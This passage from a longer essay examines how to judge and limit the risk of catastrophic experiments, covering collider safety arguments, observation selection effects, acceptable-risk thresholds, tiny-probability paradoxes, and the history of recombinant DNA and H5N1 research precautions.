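Brookhaven's STAR Collaboration also looked for strangelets directly and found none in 61 million of the most nearly head-on gold collisions (*Strangelet Search in AuAu Collisions at 200 GeV*). The resulting upper limits on strangelet production, from a few per million collisions down to about one per ten million, are far too weak to establish safety. The measurements that tested the theory were more useful because physicists could make them without waiting for an extremely rare event.

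### Records that no one survives to contradict

The Brookhaven collider closed in February 2026 after its 25th run, and WSHU's *Brookhaven National Laboratory's collider goes out with a bang* (2026) puts the total at over 300 trillion collisions of all kinds. If each run carried the same independent risk, 25 runs without a catastrophe would show only that the risk was below about 12 per cent per run. Counting collisions instead gives a bound of 1 in 100 trillion per collision, but an average run has 12 trillion collisions, so the bound per run is still 12 per cent.

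Even this calculation assumes that people could have seen a different result. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that no observer ever sees a record that includes their own destruction. If cosmic disasters destroyed 900 of 1,000 inhabited planets, people on the remaining 100 would all find that their planet had a perfect record. If disasters destroyed none, people on all 1,000 planets would find the same thing. Because of this *observation selection effect*, survivors cannot use their perfect record to tell which case they are in.

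Some evidence is not biased by the fact that we had to survive to observe it. Physicists would have lived to report a harmless strangelet, so their failure to find one is informative. Tegmark and Bostrom also recommend looking at objects whose destruction would not have harmed the earth. Nothing has turned the other planets in the solar system into strange matter or black holes, and some stars are more than ten billion years old. This approach works unless destroying one planet would also destroy its neighbours.

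The hardest case is *vacuum decay*. Empty space might not be in its most stable state, and a violent enough collision might make a small bubble of it collapse into a more stable one. The bubble would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Jaffe and colleagues thought this danger was easy to dismiss. They estimated that 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at Brookhaven energies had occurred in the part of the universe from which a bubble could have reached us by now. Because only 2 × 10¹¹ collisions were planned, they bounded the risk at 2 in 10³⁶. But nobody reached by a bubble would survive to do this calculation, and nobody could see a bubble before it arrived, because it travels as fast as light.

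Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid this problem by using the date the earth formed. The earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late. If disasters often made regions of space uninhabitable, few regions would last long enough to form a planet so late, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. If a region's chance of remaining habitable falls as e^(−*t*/*τ*), where *τ* is the average time before disaster, then the number of observers on planets formed at time *t* falls by the same factor. Using an estimate of when habitable planets form, they found that if *τ* were below 1.1 billion years, the chance of an observer's planet forming as late as the earth did would be less than 1 in 1,000.

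They concluded that such natural disasters happen at most about once in a billion years. Based on the Brookhaven report, they estimated that nature would trigger these disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would. So they put the yearly risk from colliders below 1 in a trillion.

Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the inference fails. Suppose 1,000 planets formed early and 1,000 formed late, and observers take 4.6 billion years to evolve on each. If disasters strike planets at a constant rate and destroy 90 per cent of them in that time, 100 early planets and 100 late ones will have observers. If there are no disasters, all 2,000 will. Half the inhabited planets are late ones in either case, so we can't infer from the earth's formation date how common disasters are.

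The extra factor in Tegmark and Bostrom's formula would be correct only if a disaster could prevent a planet from forming as easily as it could destroy one later. An asteroid can only hit a planet that already exists, and a strangelet would probably not stay nearby until one formed. Kent's objection therefore defeats the argument as a general one, but seems not to defeat it for vacuum decay, because no habitable planet could form in a region that a bubble had already destroyed. Vacuum decay was the case for which Tegmark and Bostrom most needed the argument.

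Kent's second objection applies either way. On the most cautious assumptions, Jaffe and colleagues' figures show only that colliders are ten times less likely than nature to cause a disaster, not 1,000 times. Even if nature destroys a planet at most once in a billion years, the yearly bound for colliders would be 1 in 10 billion instead of 1 in a trillion.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

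All these figures assume that the reasoning behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it is not. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives the chance of *X* if *A* is true, written P(*X*|*A*). But people who have to decide whether to go ahead need the overall chance:

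P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*).

In one example, a careful report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Readers think there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying these gives a one in a million risk of catastrophe from a flawed argument, which makes the total risk about 1,000 times what the report stated. Even if the report had found a catastrophe impossible, this one in a million risk would remain.

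Ordinary risks hardly need this correction. If a report puts a risk at 10 per cent, an extra one in a million makes no practical difference, and a flaw in the report could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But if the report puts the risk at one in a billion, the true risk could be above that estimate by far more than it could be below it, because the estimate is already close to zero.

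Even careful people make serious mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if readers examined all of them as closely as those in the leading journals. Hospital staff give about 1 or 2 per cent of medicines in the wrong dose. Dar and colleagues' argument about supernovae has around 30 steps. If each step had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing an error. If the chance of catastrophe were one in a thousand when the argument fails, the resulting risk would be 3 in a million, which is 150 times Dar and colleagues' main bound.

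A risk estimate can be wrong in three ways. The calculation may contain a mistake, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The model may leave something out, as the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb left out the effect of lithium-7. Or the underlying theory may be inadequate. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity keeps it warm. Choosing pessimistic values, as the physicists did before Trinity, helps against errors of measurement, but it would not have prevented Kelvin's error.

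Physicists have had to revise their safety arguments for colliders several times. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, writes that physicists said in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make black holes. In 2001 two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider might. A 2003 CERN report concluded that the black holes would evaporate, but a prominent physicist questioned this the next year. The 2008 analysis of white dwarfs followed. Johnson says that CERN stopped relying on evaporation at that point, although Ellis and colleagues still used it as one of their arguments.

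This history supports a fairly high estimate of the chance that any one argument is flawed. It is weaker evidence of danger, because the conclusion stayed the same each time the argument changed. Johnson suspects the physicists were looking for reasons to support a conclusion they had already reached. The same people often design the experiments and judge their safety, and four of the five people who wrote CERN's 2008 review worked there. Sometimes the safety argument also depends on facts the experiment is meant to discover. For example, no one had observed a black hole evaporating, and physicists hoped the collider might let them.

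The hardest number to choose is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. With the other figures unchanged, the overall risk in Ord and colleagues' example would be:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what this number should be for a collider. A mistake in a safety proof does not make the technology dangerous. An arithmetical error in the atmospheric ignition report, for example, would not have made the air burn. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that an estimate of one in a billion is too confident than for producing a better estimate.

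### Adding a second argument

A second argument that does not depend on the first can reduce the risk from a flaw in the first. Suppose each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and either one is enough to establish the one-in-a-billion figure. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe in that case is one in a thousand, the second term of the formula falls from one in a million to one in a billion, and the total risk is about two in a billion.

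This improvement is much smaller if the arguments share a weakness. If the second argument also failed in a tenth of the cases where the first did, the total risk would be roughly 1 in 10 million, about 50 times as high. Kent warned that the theoretical and observational cases against killer strangelets are not independent, because the bounds from the Moon and supernovae rely on some of the same theory. If physicists are badly wrong about strange matter, they may also be wrong about how it would behave on the Moon.

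Ord and colleagues consider Giddings and Mangano's paper a good example of how to combine arguments, since each part covers the failure of the one before it. The first two parts are related in that the second becomes stronger if the first fails. A black hole would lose its charge through a process that depends on nearly the same physics as Hawking radiation. If that physics is wrong and black holes do not evaporate, they probably keep their charge as well, so those made by cosmic rays would stop inside the earth.

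Other checks can catch mistakes within a single argument. Separate groups can repeat the calculations. One team can make the case for safety while a second looks for flaws in it, as Kent did with the Brookhaven bounds. If a model also predicts smaller, more common accidents, people can compare those predictions with what happens. This last check avoids the main difficulty with clean records because it can show that a model is wrong before a catastrophe occurs.

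### Does this forbid everything?

The formula always leaves some risk of catastrophe, even from dropping a pencil, because any argument that an action is safe might be flawed. Ord and colleagues argue that this risk is no reason to avoid dropping the pencil, even though the loss would be enormous. Nobody knows of any way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so. The two tiny risks cancel out, and people can decide on ordinary grounds whether to drop it.

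This reply works for pencils because there is no reason to fear one action more than the other, but physicists could leave a collider switched off without any comparable danger. People therefore still have to judge how plausible the feared mechanism is, which they can express as the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument fails. That chance should be far below one in a thousand for a mechanism that contradicts well-tested physics in several separate ways.

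The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. Ord and colleagues suppose, very pessimistically, a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. The reported risk of one in a billion then gets 90 per cent of the weight, and the corrected risk of one in a million gets 10 per cent. The result is about one in 10 million, still 100 times the reported risk.

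## How small a chance of catastrophe is small enough

A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people on earth amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Many people would call that risk negligible, but no government would knowingly approve an experiment that was going to kill 8,000 people.

Kent applied this arithmetic to the published bounds on the risk from Brookhaven's collider. The world then had about six billion people, so the main bound based on exploding stars, 2 in 100 million, allowed for up to 120 expected deaths. The most cautious bound based on the Moon, 1 in 100,000, allowed for up to 60,000. These are upper limits, and the true figure may be zero. But Kent was confident that politicians would have rejected the collider if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people, and guessed that most people would put the acceptable number below about ten.

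The leader of CERN's safety panel called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Each person's own risk would indeed be tiny, at most 2 in 100 million, or about an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. Kent's reply assumes that a gamble with lives is at least as bad as losing the average number for certain, and that losing many lives is at least as bad as losing one life that many times over. The second assumption seems safe for extinction, which also prevents all later generations. The first is easier to doubt, since some people would prefer a gamble that will almost certainly kill nobody to an option that will certainly kill 120.

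### A limit borrowed from nuclear waste

To find a stricter standard, Kent looked at how Britain's National Radiological Protection Board regulated the disposal of solid nuclear waste. The board required the risk of serious harm to stay below 1 in 100,000 a year, and wanted operators to keep reducing it until it was below 1 in a million. These figures applied to the people most at risk, usually a group of a few to a few hundred.

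Kent read this as a refusal to accept more than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing about five people, or five millionths of an expected death per year. Dividing that by six billion people limits the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone to about one in a million billion (10¹⁵). Risk aversion would lower the limit further, though Kent did not say by how much.

Counting future people lowers the limit much more. Suppose ten billion people are alive at any time, each lives for 100 years, and humanity lasts for another billion years. Extinction would then prevent 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times as many as it would end immediately, so the limit falls to one in 10²² per year. Kent admits that this step is controversial, because it is unclear who is harmed when a life never begins. But the radiation board required at least as much protection for future people as for those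 alive now. Kent also suggests asking whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone and leaving the planet habitable. Anyone who answers yes already gives future lives great weight.

The limit depends heavily on which existing policy one copies. If the board aimed to protect each individual, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction would satisfy its stricter figure, because nobody's risk would exceed one in a million. The limit falls to one in 10¹⁵ only if the board aimed to keep total expected deaths low. Other policies allow far more deaths. Matching the roughly 13,000 deaths from American coal pollution in 2010 would allow a yearly extinction risk of about 2 in a million. Governments tolerated those deaths because people wanted the electricity, so a limit taken from one activity may not suit another with a different benefit.

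Kent partly accepted this objection about benefits. People would refuse to let the collider kill 120 people even though they know it has scientific value, so that comparison already accounts for the benefits, but the limit of one in 10¹⁵ does not. The collider might have a small chance of leading to a discovery that saves many lives, and that chance could easily be greater than one in 10¹⁵. There might also be unforeseen harms. Kent answered that supporters should then argue that the benefits justify the risk, instead of calling the risk negligible.

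Another objection is that such strict limits would stop much useful activity. Kent replied that nobody had tried very hard to meet them. More theoretical work, perhaps with some cautious preliminary experiments to test the new physics, could almost certainly have reduced the collider bounds a lot. But a limit of one in 10¹⁵ would be much harder to meet. If a safety argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe when it is flawed would have to be below one in a trillion. That seems hard to justify, except for dangers that hardly anyone takes seriously.

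Officials at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a more lenient standard, the "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial extinction risk if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the earth about once in 100 million years and might well cause human extinction, so the test would allow a risk of up to about one in a billion a year. Kent objects that one danger does not excuse adding another. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by pointing out that everyone now alive will probably die within 120 years. The asteroid risk would be relevant if the new technology reduced it, but a collider does not.

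### Who sets the limit

The American government has been much stricter with private companies than with its own experiments, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016). The Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration often act when a product or pollutant has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. Yet the Department of Energy started the Brookhaven collider after its advisers had said that 1 in 10,000 was a comfortable upper bound on the risk to everyone.

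The contrast is a little unfair, because the collider figure was an upper bound from one model and the advisers had other reasons to think there was no danger. Regulators also make exceptions. The Environmental Protection Agency may accept a lifetime risk of up to 1 in 10,000 for the people most exposed to a toxic waste site. But even that limit applies to individuals near one site, whereas the collider bound covered the whole world.

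The department could easily be lenient because it supervised its own safety. Congress gave this power to its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, in 1946, and the department inherited it. Johnson writes that under self-regulation the agency buried radioactive waste in cardboard boxes and injected unwitting people with plutonium. In the 1990s a government task force recommended an outside regulator, but the reform stalled.

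Physicists who would die with everyone else if an experiment went wrong may still accept a risk that isn't worthwhile for other people, because their careers depend on the results. Johnson makes this point with a story about the astronaut Mike Mullane, who stayed on the space shuttle's upper deck during re-entry to enjoy the view when he was supposed to be downstairs by the escape hatch, ready to help the crew bail out. The whole crew shared the danger, but only Mullane got the view. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner noted that every member of Brookhaven's safety panel either planned to take part in the experiments or wanted to use the data.

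Courts have given little guidance on how much risk is acceptable. In 1997 opponents sued to stop NASA from launching Cassini, a spacecraft that carried plutonium. The judge asked only whether NASA had considered the dangers, not whether they were acceptable. Judges have been bolder in private disputes. In a 1946 case that Johnson cites, about coal mining that might make railway tracks subside, an appeal court declared that it would "not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Johnson wants courts to review potentially catastrophic government experiments without deferring to the agency, because judges have no stake in the result. But judges would still need advice from experts, who may have a stake themselves. About half the world's particle physicists, for example, do research at CERN.

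Kent proposes that society, including experts with no stake in the debate, agree on acceptable limits well before anyone proposes a particular experiment. This would make it harder to choose a limit to fit the desired answer. Kent also thinks the limit should follow majority opinion, which nobody had properly measured.

Even a fair national process would give most of the people at risk no say. Congress answers to Americans, and CERN had 21 member states when Johnson wrote about it, but a catastrophe would kill people everywhere. Requiring the approval of a worldwide majority, as Häggström proposes for AI, would be much better, although the majority could still overrule a minority and future people could not vote. The case for a strict limit is therefore strongest when the people who would gain are a small fraction of those at risk.

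### When a small risk deserves attention

A society also has to decide which risks to investigate. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. People who want to dismiss a catastrophic risk therefore need much stronger evidence than people who want to examine it. Hospitals similarly check many healthy people for heart attacks because missing a real one is far worse than a false alarm.

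Price uses the space shuttle Challenger to show what can happen when decision-makers dismiss a warning. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them, and the shuttle exploded in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, whereas engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. A strict limit on risk gives little protection if the people who want to go ahead also estimate the risk.

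For AI that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests commercial aviation as a very crude guide to acceptable risk. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one in 10 million flights. Price treats this rate as an upper bound. A one in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people would still mean 800 expected deaths.

An airliner carries far fewer people than that. If each accident killed 200 people, the expected deaths per flight would be 0.00002. An extinction risk with the same number of expected deaths would be about 1 in 400 trillion, which is close to Kent's limit. So Price and Kent differ mainly because Price uses aviation's chance of an accident, while Kent's method holds the expected deaths constant.

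One objection is that anyone could block anything by describing a sufficiently terrible disaster. Price replies that people should consider the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and that experts' probability estimates for AI are far from tiny. This is a good answer for AI, but it doesn't settle what to do when the probability really is tiny.

### Tiny chances and enormous stakes

If a planner maximizes expected value, a large enough stake can outweigh any probability, however small. With 10¹⁷ future lives at stake, the planner should let a million people die if that reduces the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 100 billion. The same reasoning can support a reckless experiment if it has a tiny chance of saving or creating enough lives.

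*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to avoid such conclusions. Suppose a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years, and then keeps offering trades that multiply the possible reward by ten and its probability by 0.999. Each trade seems worth taking because it barely changes the odds. After 50,000 trades, she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and she dies that night.

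There are only three ways to respond, and each has a price:

- *Accept all the trades.* Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness. Someone who reasons this way will also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward. A civilisation could then spend nearly everything on hopeless research into infinite happiness when it could have built an excellent society.
- *Refuse one of them.* This is timidity. At some point, no increase in the reward can make up for a slight fall in the odds. The usual explanation is that value has an upper limit, but then the right choice on earth may depend on how many happy people live in distant galaxies, because they might already have brought the total close to the limit.
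- *Deny that the trades add up.* Each ticket is better than the last, yet the final one is not better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the condition that also caused trouble for rules against catastrophic risk.

*How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. This would stop the devil's trades, but any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. With a threshold of one in a million, a society would count an extinction risk of 1.1 in a million but ignore one of 0.9 in a million. A thousand experiments that each carried the smaller risk would together carry a risk of about 0.09 per cent, or 7 million expected deaths.

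People can also divide one risk into many by separately counting slightly different ways an experiment might destroy the world, each with a probability below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, which ranks the outcomes from worst to best and uses the extreme ends only to break ties. But Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the proposal either gives some tiny chances the same excessive influence or leads to circular preferences.

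Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a more modest reason to ignore tiny probabilities. It points out that evidence is usually too coarse to determine them precisely, and argues that rounding them to zero is then sometimes reasonable. This argument applies to many far-fetched disasters. However, if the evidence is too coarse to show that a risk is one in 10¹⁵, it also can't show that the risk is lower. When people have a specific reason to fear an experiment and can safely do without it, this uncertainty counts against rounding down.

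Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, considers a donor who can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save a life, or on research with perhaps a 1-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Wilkinson accepts that the donor should choose the research, a conclusion most people find absurd, because the alternatives have even stranger results. Someone who rejects this conclusion may have to let the choice depend on events in ancient Egypt that nobody can now affect.

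Wilkinson also doubts that people's instincts about small probabilities are reliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as when the chance was one in a million. This is a good reason to distrust quick reactions to tiny risks, but a weaker reason to support the research, since the numbers in that choice are just as hard to grasp.

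Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, objects that this reasoning would in practice make people constantly chase tiny chances of infinite value, since nobody can be completely sure that infinite value is impossible. Kent's limit of one in 10²² has a similar problem. At that level, a far-fetched story about how a collider might one day save humanity matters as much as one about how it might destroy the earth. Nobody can weigh such stories with any confidence, so neither is a good basis for deciding what to do. By contrast, when a specific mechanism has a one in a million chance of causing catastrophe, experts can examine the mechanism and people can reduce the chance.

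### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Risk aversion might seem to solve this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists it among four major challenges to the standard theory, and Buchak's risk-weighted rule is a leading alternative. If the rule squares the probabilities of better outcomes, it treats a one-in-a-million chance of a reward as one in a trillion.

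This raises the reward needed to justify a given risk under the rule, but Beckstead and Thomas point out that the rule still faces their paradox. If there is no limit to how valuable a reward can be, a reward a million times larger makes up for the lower weight.

The rule also has trouble producing very strict limits on catastrophe. Squaring the chance of survival roughly doubles the weight of a small risk, and raising it to the thousandth power multiplies that weight by about a thousand. Compton's three in a million would then count as about 0.3 per cent. But someone who applied the same power everywhere would give a 99 per cent chance of winning a bet a weight of only 0.00004, and so would treat losing as nearly certain. Tightening the limit from one in a million to one in 10¹⁵ would take a power of a billion.

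Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues against giving risk extra weight because, across a long series of decisions, nearly everyone would prefer a policy of always choosing the highest expected value. This argument is persuasive for ordinary choices, where later successes can make up for earlier losses, but much less so for a choice that might end the series.

### From one in 10¹⁵ to 97 per cent

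Bostrom found that launching a superintelligent system could be better than never launching it, even at a 97 per cent risk of killing everyone. Kent's limit is nearly a million billion times lower, though it applies to each year and Bostrom's applies to a single launch. They could reach such different numbers without disagreeing about any fact, because they compare different things.

A *break-even chance* is the chance of catastrophe at which going ahead is as good as refusing. If refusing gives people *R* years of life in total and a successful attempt gives them *S*, the break-even chance is 1 − *R*/*S*. The table assumes that eight billion people have 40 years left on average and that a catastrophe would kill them all immediately. It uses Kent's figure of 10¹⁷ future lives of 100 years each. It also assumes that refusing only delays the technology, so later generations can still get any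 benefits from a safer version.

| What success would do | Break-even chance, counting only people alive now | Break-even chance, also counting future people |
|---|---|---|
| Save 10 lives | 1 in 800 million | 1 in 2.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Give everyone alive one more year | 2.4% | 1 in 1.25 billion |
| Give everyone alive 1,360 more years | 97% | 1 in 920,000 |
| Remove a 10% chance that everyone will soon die anyway | 10% | 10% |

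The figures differ mostly because the benefits differ. Kent guessed that people would accept fewer than about ten deaths for the collider, which puts the collider near the first row. The radiation policy is stricter still, allowing only five millionths of a death per year. Bostrom's figure is in the third row, where success would give everyone alive 35 times as long to live.

Counting future people lowers the break-even chance in that row from 97 per cent to about one in a million. The extra centuries are a large gain for people who would otherwise die, but a very small one compared with a billion years of human life. The drop depends on later generations getting longer lives even if the present generation refuses. If refusing meant that nobody ever got them, the break-even chance would stay above 90 per cent even with future people included.

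When doing nothing also threatens humanity's survival, as in the last row, it makes no difference whose lives count, because refusing and going ahead put the same people at risk. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future can therefore accept a large risk to remove a larger one, but not to lengthen the lives of people now alive. For Bostrom's patients, death from old age is a danger of doing nothing, but it does not threaten humanity's survival.

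A risk below the break-even chance can still be too high if people can wait. A technology with an 8 per cent risk passes the test in the last row, since it raises humanity's chance of survival from 90 to 92 per cent. But if the 10 per cent danger is spread evenly over a century, and ten years of research would cut the technology's own risk to 1 per cent, waiting those ten years would raise the chance of survival to about 98 per cent.

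## Which precautions work: the record in biology

People can lower the risk of a trial by waiting or by changing how they run it. Biologists have tried most of the available precautions. Unlike reactor designers, they work with organisms that reproduce, so a few escaped bacteria can become billions, and a small experiment can still cause a very large accident.

### Eight precautions

| Precaution | What it protects against | How it fails |
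|---|---|---|
| Smaller scale | Harm that grows with the amount in use | The organism multiplies, or the danger appears only at full scale |
| Physical containment, such as airlocks | Escape | Workers make mistakes, or somebody removes the material on purpose |
| Biological containment (organisms too weak to live outside) | Spread after an escape | The organism survives in unusual conditions or passes its genes to a hardier one |
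| Monitoring | Harm that starts small and grows slowly | Nobody looks in the right place, or the harm appears too late |
| Stopping rules | Pressure to carry on after a bad sign | People explain the sign away, or the first sign is the catastrophe |
| Pauses between stages | Moving on before results arrive | Nobody uses the time to answer the open question |
| Independent review | Researchers' bias towards their own work | Reviewers share the bias or do not recognise the danger |
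| A safer experiment | The danger itself, because nobody creates it | It answers a slightly different question |

Some precautions back each other up. Suppose a laboratory has a 1 per cent chance each year of letting an organism escape, and an escaped organism has a 1-in-1,000 chance of establishing itself outside. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 100,000 a year. Monitoring and stopping rules add little when the harm is irreversible, because they usually depend on seeing some harm first.

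### The moratorium on gene splicing

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg proposed to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a common gut bacterium. This would have been the first recombinant DNA experiment. Some colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacterium infected a laboratory worker and caused cancer, and Berg cancelled the experiment.

The worry spread, and in July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences published a letter in *Science* and *Nature*. The committee asked scientists to put off the experiments that seemed most hazardous until they understood the risks better. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, to draw up safety rules, and called for an international meeting. Scientists observed the moratorium voluntarily. The meeting took place at Asilomar, California, in February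 1975. After four days the participants agreed to continue the moratorium on the riskiest experiments and to do the rest under safety guidelines.

The NIH issued formal rules in June 1976 that matched containment to the estimated hazard. The most hazardous experiments they allowed required buildings with airlocks, shower rooms and equipment to decontaminate the air. Scientists doing the more dangerous work also had to use bacteria shown to be too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They usually used *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that geneticists had worked with for more than thirty years.

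The rules banned six kinds of experiment unless the NIH made an exception. These included growing more than ten litres of culture, releasing altered organisms into the environment, and giving drug resistance to organisms that cause disease. Morone and Woodhouse think it helped greatly that the rules could limit the damage from an accident, as containment buildings could limit it for the smaller early nuclear reactors.

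### Testing the danger itself

Researchers then investigated whether the feared disaster could happen. An altered organism would have to escape and then either establish itself or pass its new genes to another organism, and those genes would have to make the organism carrying them harmful. Researchers could study each step separately without risking the disaster.

In at least four sets of studies, volunteers swallowed large numbers of K-12 bacteria, up to ten billion, and all the bacteria died within a few days. In another study, 64 people worked with K-12 using only standard precautions, and the strain never appeared in their stools in two years. By the rule of three, finding no carriers among 64 people excludes only a carrier rate above about 5 per cent, but other evidence supported the result. Among almost 4,000 infections caught in laboratories, only two involved any type of *E. coli*,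 and neither patient infected anyone else.

The NIH also funded a "worst-case" experiment, in which researchers tried to make a dangerous organism. They put a virus's DNA into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. Only one of 13 combinations caused illness, and it did so much less often than the virus would have on its own.

A minority of scientists were not reassured, arguing that the one combination that caused illness was a route for disease that could not have existed without gene splicing. Hamsters in a related experiment developed tumours under some less likely conditions. Experts at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, warned that antibiotics, diet or starvation might help bacteria settle in the gut, and wanted more tests.

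Most scientists nevertheless concluded that the danger was very small. A group of mostly virologists met at Ascot, England, in 1978 and decided that viral DNA inside K-12 was no more dangerous than the virus itself, and usually less so. Putting a deadly virus's DNA into K-12, the technique that had caused the alarm, could therefore be a safer way to study the virus than handling it directly.

The NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978, 1980, 1981 and 1982, and by spring 1982 it no longer banned any category of experiment. The guidelines themselves were still in place in August 2026, when NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy for all biohazards, including those that do not involve gene splicing.

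### What the good outcome shows

By the late 1980s scientists had done thousands of recombinant DNA experiments without any known harm to health. This record alone does not show that the moratorium was unnecessary or that it prevented a disaster.

Suppose that, on the evidence available in 1974, the research had a 5 per cent chance of starting an epidemic. A clean record would then have been 95 per cent likely, compared with 100 per cent if there was no danger. The clean record therefore hardly helps to distinguish a 5 per cent risk from none. Many of the experiments also took place under containment, so their safety is weak evidence about what would have happened without it.

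The hazard tests are much better evidence, because at least some of them would probably have come out differently if the danger had been large. They showed that most of the early fears were mistaken. But nobody had those results in 1974, so the fears could still have been reasonable.

Critics suggested another reason why the episode ended well. Members of Congress proposed 16 bills to regulate the research in 1977, and scientists may have played down their doubts to avoid outside control. The NIH also funded the research it regulated. Morone and Woodhouse reply that the Atomic Energy Commission had the same double role, yet experts kept arguing about reactors. This is only a partial answer, since reactor rules mainly restricted industry, while the proposed laws would have restricted scientists' own work.

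### Making influenza spread

Berg's critics feared that somebody might make a dangerous organism by accident. In September 2011, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his team had deliberately made a version of H5N1 bird flu that passed easily between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin soon presented similar work. Both teams wanted to know how easily the virus could become a greater threat in nature.

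Most of the few people who had caught H5N1 had caught it directly from birds (Rozell, *Dangerous Science*, 2020). Estimates of its fatality rate in people range from 1 to 60 per cent. The 1918 influenza killed perhaps 2 to 5 per cent of those it infected, or tens of millions of people.

The first dispute was about publication. In November 2011 an American advisory board on biosecurity recommended leaving the methods out of both papers, in case terrorists used them. Leading influenza laboratories agreed to a voluntary pause in January 2012, and the board reversed its advice two months later. New funding rules in 2013 required researchers, among other things, to address an important public health question and show that no safer alternative could achieve the same goal.

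Attention turned to laboratory accidents in 2014. Workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have breathed in or touched live anthrax bacteria. Another CDC laboratory contaminated a weak flu sample with a dangerous strain. Six vials of live smallpox virus turned up in storage at a government laboratory in Maryland, although only two laboratories in the world were supposed to have any. These physical containment failures happened at some of the world's best-equipped institutions. In October the government paused funding for this type of influenza research.

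Review had not worked well either. Kawaoka's laboratory had made a virus similar to the 1918 flu strain, and his university's reviewers did not classify the work as research of concern, though biosecurity experts agreed that it clearly was. Journals did no better. One publisher received 74,000 biology manuscripts over three years, flagged 28 as possible security concerns and rejected none of them.

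### How often a virus would escape

During the pause, the government paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, $1.1 million to assess the risks and benefits. Its draft report found that most of the research was no riskier than work on natural flu strains. But for a strain as dangerous as the 1918 virus, it estimated that a laboratory accident would cause a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, killing up to 80 million people.

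Critics complained that the report's units obscured the risk. Those rates amount to a 0.8 to 16 per cent chance of such a pandemic over a century. If each one killed 80 million people, deaths would average about 6,000 to 143,000 a year.

The two ends of that range differ by a factor of 23, and two independent estimates could easily differ by a factor of thousands. An analyst calculates expected deaths by multiplying the number of laboratories by the chance that a virus escapes from each, the chance that an escape starts a pandemic, and the number of people the pandemic would kill. If one analyst's figures for the last three are each ten times higher than another's, their answers will differ by a factor of 1,000.

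Analysts have plenty of room to disagree, and more precise arithmetic would not settle their disagreements. No definitive list of high-security laboratories existed, so even their number was uncertain. Estimates of how deadly H5N1 is differ by a factor of 60. Analysts also have to choose which past accidents to count, and it is unclear how much an accident with anthrax reveals about a flu laboratory.

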